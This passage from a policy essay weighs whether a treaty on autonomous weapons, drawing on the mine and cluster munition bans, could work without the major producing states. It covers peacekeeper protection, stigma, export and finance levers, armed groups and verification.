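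The other effect is on peacekeepers. The CCW's 1980 protocol on mines already requires parties to protect UN missions, for example by telling them where minefields are. Under Article 9 of the convention, a state that leaves a protocol with such provisions during an armed conflict remains bound by it until the UN's functions in the area have ended. Troop contributors could ask for a similar clause on autonomous weapons, which might require commanders to keep the weapons out of areas where they know UN patrols are working.

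### Would a treaty without the makers be empty?

The case against a treaty without the states that make autonomous weapons is that the states most likely to use them would not join, and most of those that did could not use them anyway. The few parties with exposed borders would give up a useful weapon while their enemies kept it. Such a treaty might also make it easier for the major powers to leave the Geneva talks, where they have at least accepted that a person must exercise judgement and control.

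Human Rights Watch replies that a strong treaty stigmatises a weapon even for states that do not join. It adds that more than half of the world's cluster munition stockpilers, and two-thirds of its producers and users, took part in Norway's process. A treaty process can therefore attract some weapon makers even if the largest stay out. For autonomous weapons, the participants might include Brazil, Belgium and perhaps France or Germany.

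Supporters usually name three ways a treaty can affect states that don't join it, and some would work better here than others. One of them, stigma, has already had some effect, though it apparently led STM, the maker of the Kargu-2, to change only its advertising.

Export rules could do more. Makers of loitering munitions depend on foreign customers, and parties could promise not to buy a banned type or let its parts cross their territory. Makers could still sell to other buyers, however, and Azerbaijan's success with these weapons in 2020 has made them more attractive. Transit bans are also hard to enforce against an ally. American cluster munitions for Ukraine reportedly passed through Germany, a party to the convention banning them.

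Finance is the weakest of the three. Several countries forbid investment in cluster munitions, and Norway's state pension fund began excluding companies that made them in 2005, three years before the treaty. Cluster munitions were a small line of business that a large company could drop, whereas autonomous targeting is a growing business with governments as both customers and investors. Much of it also depends on cameras and processors that go into cars and phones.

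Armed groups are a separate problem because they cannot join treaties, and they are the main suspects in most of the attacks on peacekeepers described above. The mine ban offers some encouragement, since Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation, has persuaded dozens of armed groups to pledge not to use anti-personnel mines. A group that wants recognition may have more reason to keep such a promise than a major power has to sign a treaty.

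On balance, a treaty without the states that make autonomous weapons would be worth having if it contained rules that matter among its members, such as limits on purchases, transfers and police use. In its first years, it would do little to protect a soldier from the army of a state that had not joined. Supporters who promise that protection make it easier for critics to call the treaty empty.

### Mines can be counted

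These arguments draw heavily on the campaign against mines, but autonomous weapons differ from mines in ways that weaken the comparison. A deminer can dig up a mine, photograph it and often trace it to its maker, and a government can destroy its stock in front of witnesses. Autonomy may be only a software setting, and an army that deleted the software could reinstall it overnight.

In *How (not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue that campaigners followed the model of earlier weapons bans too closely. In their view, that model fits poorly because autonomy is a function, not a category of weapon. They recommend asking for a general duty to keep human control over the use of force. Such a duty would avoid disputes over which machines count, but outsiders would find it just as hard to check.

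Victims of autonomous weapons are also less visible than mine victims were. Mines were injuring many thousands of people a year when the Ottawa talks began, and survivors attended the talks. In October 2026 Løvold mentioned reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine, but, as in Libya, it is hard to prove that a weapon chose its own target. Stigma depends on naming an offender, which may be impossible without that proof.

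The ICRC (2026) prefers to cite blinding lasers, which the CCW banned in 1995 before their use became widespread. The precedent is attractive because the parties agreed on the ban by consensus and China, Russia and the United States all accepted it. But the ban covered a narrow type of weapon, designed to blind people permanently, and armies lost little by giving it up compared with what they would lose by giving up autonomous targeting.

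A treaty could solve part of the verification problem by requiring the kind of records implied by Costa Rica's call for verifiable control. The armies of France or Brazil could accept this requirement without waiting for Russia. A party with missing records would have to explain why, and if the treaty also covered strikes that hit UN missions, a country contributing troops would have somewhere to send its questions.
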